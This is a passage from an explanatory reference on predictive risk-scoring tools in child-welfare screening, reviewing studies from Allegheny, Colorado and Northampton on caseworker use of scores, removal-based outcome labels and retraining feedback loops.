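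This simulation supports the critics' view of the score and the supporters' view of the combined process. It also gives an agency a good reason not to automate the decision. The Colorado tool uses no information about the current allegation, so an agency that followed it automatically would be ignoring what the caller had just said.

Overrides can contain useful information in Allegheny too. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite work by De-Arteaga and others on a technical fault that made the tool show some incorrect scores. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong. But discretion doesn't always favour the disadvantaged group. Grimon and Mills cite Albright's research on Kentucky bail decisions as an example of people overriding recommendations in ways that reinforced existing biases.

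### How caseworkers read a score

A score can affect equality only if staff pay attention to it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studies transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports soon after the county introduced a similar tool. A random subset of the teams could see scores, and they were supposed to discuss a report and reach an initial view before looking up its score.

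When the score matched their view, caseworkers noted the agreement and moved on. They mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant.

When a score was surprisingly high or low, caseworkers usually explained why they thought the tool was wrong. They argued that it gave too much weight to a family's history or to risk factors such as alcohol, and that it lacked context. In one case, they screened out a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier problems. Some of these explanations were guesses, since several caseworkers did not know which records the tool used.

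Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports in which a high score changed the decision. The scores were 16 and 20, and both times the team moved towards further action. They found no significant association between scores and decisions, but the sample was too small to rule out that a score ten points higher nearly doubles the odds of an investigation. Caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them.

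The way scores are displayed may encourage people to misread them. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, a score of 15 meant a 14% predicted chance of removal, while the maximum score of 20 meant 48%. Staff could see these percentages but seem to have discussed only the score. A 15 sounds like three-quarters of the maximum risk, but it is less than a third.

These transcripts suggest that a score without a default probably changes few decisions directly. If the benefits in the Colorado trial were real, they must then have come from something else. Grimon and Mills found that teams with access to the score mentioned siblings and custody more often, and used more words about timing, such as "new" and "prior". They suggest that a quick summary of the family's history left staff freer to think about what had changed. In that trial, staff saw the score before they deliberated, while in Douglas County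 they saw it after forming a view, which may have made it easier to dismiss.

The effect on racial gaps in Allegheny may come more from the county's default of investigating high-scoring reports than from the information in the score. An agency that bought the same model but didn't adopt the default should not expect the same result.

### When later removals define a mistake

Rittenhouse and colleagues also examined whether screening became more accurate. They counted a report as a false negative if screeners turned it away and investigators removed a child within six months, and as a false positive if screeners sent it for investigation and no removal followed within six months. The figures below are shares of all reports, not the error rates used elsewhere in this reference.

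| Per 1,000 reports | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned away, then a removal | 15.0 | 11.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 |
| Investigated, no removal | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |
| Investigated, no substantiated allegation | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

Every kind of mistake became less common in both groups, but the gap in missed cases did not narrow. Screeners missed about 15 more cases per 1,000 reports involving Black children than per 1,000 involving white children, both before and after they began using the tool. The improvement was 22% for white children and 11% for Black children.

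The larger problem is that the researchers judged the tool by removals, the same label it was trained on. As a result, a removal that should never have happened counts as a case that screeners missed.

Suppose screeners turn away 30 reports that later end in removal, and 10 of those removals are unnecessary. If the tool leads screeners to investigate all 30 families immediately, the records will show 30 fewer missed cases, although 10 of the families should have been left alone.

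Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that removals can be mistaken or biased, but argue that the trend is still informative because the tool is unlikely to have changed how often investigators make such mistakes. This argument depends on the share of unnecessary removals staying constant. If a third of the removals of Black children were unnecessary in both periods, true missed cases would have fallen from about 20 to 18 per 1,000, which is still an improvement of 11%. But a model trained on past removals could well change the mix of cases, and therefore that share, by steering investigations towards families who resemble those whom investigators wrongly separated before.

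The objection does not apply equally to every result.

| Result | Measure of need | Could biased removal labels distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall gaps in screening and removal in Allegheny | None | No, but it can't show whether need was equal |
| Screening gap at equal scores in Allegheny | A score that predicts removal | Yes |
| False negatives, and false positives based on removals | Later removal | Yes |
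| False positives based on substantiated allegations | The investigator's finding | Not directly, but investigators may share the same bias |
| Injury admissions in Colorado | Hospital records | Very little |

Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimated the unwarranted disparity in screening, using a version of the Michigan method that does not require random assignment. The disparity fell from between 8.8 and 10.4 points to between 6.2 and 7.2. They again measured need by later removal, but report similar results with later investigations. Both measures come from the agency, so this estimate has the same weakness.

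Hospital records are also flawed, since doctors may suspect abuse more readily in Black families and some families go to hospital less often. Random assignment in the Colorado trial addresses most of this problem, because these flaws affect children with and without a score alike. The tool also had no significant effect on how often children went to hospital overall, so the fall in injuries probably did not happen because families avoided care.

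The injury result is the best evidence that a tool trained on removals can make children safer, but the trial included too few Black children to show much about racial equality. The Allegheny study has enough Black families to measure racial gaps, but no outside measure of harm. Linking Allegheny's reports to hospital records from before and after August 2016 would provide a partial one, and Vaithianathan and colleagues have already shown that the two sets of records can be matched.

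### How one model's scores become the next model's labels

Even if a tool makes decisions fairer at first, it can affect the data that developers use to train its replacement. The ACLU's auditors described this feedback loop, in which high scores help cause the removals that seem to confirm the scores.

The severity of the loop depends on how developers treat uninvestigated reports. Suppose the agency receives 1,000 reports about each of two groups, and 10% of the reports about each group would lead to removal if investigated. Screeners investigate 400 reports about group one and 500 about group two, leading to 40 and 50 removals.

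If the developers count uninvestigated reports as negative, the model learns a risk of 4% for group one and 5% for group two. An agency that divides its 900 investigations in proportion to these risks will again investigate 400 families in group one and 500 in group two, and the next records will show the same gap. If it instead investigates the families with the highest scores first, all 900 will be from group two, and the next model will learn a risk of zero for group one and 9% for group two.

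If the developers train only on investigated reports, the model learns 10% for both groups, and the loop disappears in this example. Allegheny's second model was trained this way, which offers some protection. But this doesn't correct for bias in the removal decisions, and the estimates can still be wrong if screeners choose cases using information that isn't recorded in the file.

There is evidence for parts of the loop. In Allegheny, the tool made screeners more likely to investigate high-scoring reports, so it influences which children can receive a label. Investigators there don't see the score, which should stop it from directly affecting their judgement.

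For *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) ran a randomised trial in Northampton County with 4,752 reports. Investigation supervisors could see a risk score for some cases. Access to the score increased foster-care placements among the children with the highest predicted risk. A future model trained on those placements would therefore learn partly from the effects of the current one.

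This would be harmless if the extra placements were justified. The trial found fewer later reports of maltreatment and no evidence that racial gaps widened. However, the placements themselves could partly explain the fall in reports, since a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that a neighbour or teacher might have reported.

The loop looks weaker in the trial by Grimon and Mills, where high-scoring children were no more likely to get an investigation when staff could see the score. The trial also found no significant effect on removals, but it was too small to detect even a fairly large one.

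A high score can lead to a higher score later, even if the tool is never retrained. Most of the Colorado tool's predictive power comes from a family's past contact with child protection, and 30% of the children with the highest score had had an investigation in the previous year. If a new investigation adds to that history, it can raise the family's score the next time someone calls to report them, even if the investigator found nothing wrong.

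None of these studies compares a model trained on records from before a tool was introduced with one trained on records from after, so they cannot show how much bias the whole feedback loop adds. An agency could measure this by continuing to hide the score for a random sample of families, whose labels the tool would not directly affect. Collecting enough labels would take a long time. About 2% of the children in the Colorado trial entered foster care, so fewer than 50 of those in the half without a score would have been removed in 17 months, whereas the developers had trained the original model on about 500,000 records.
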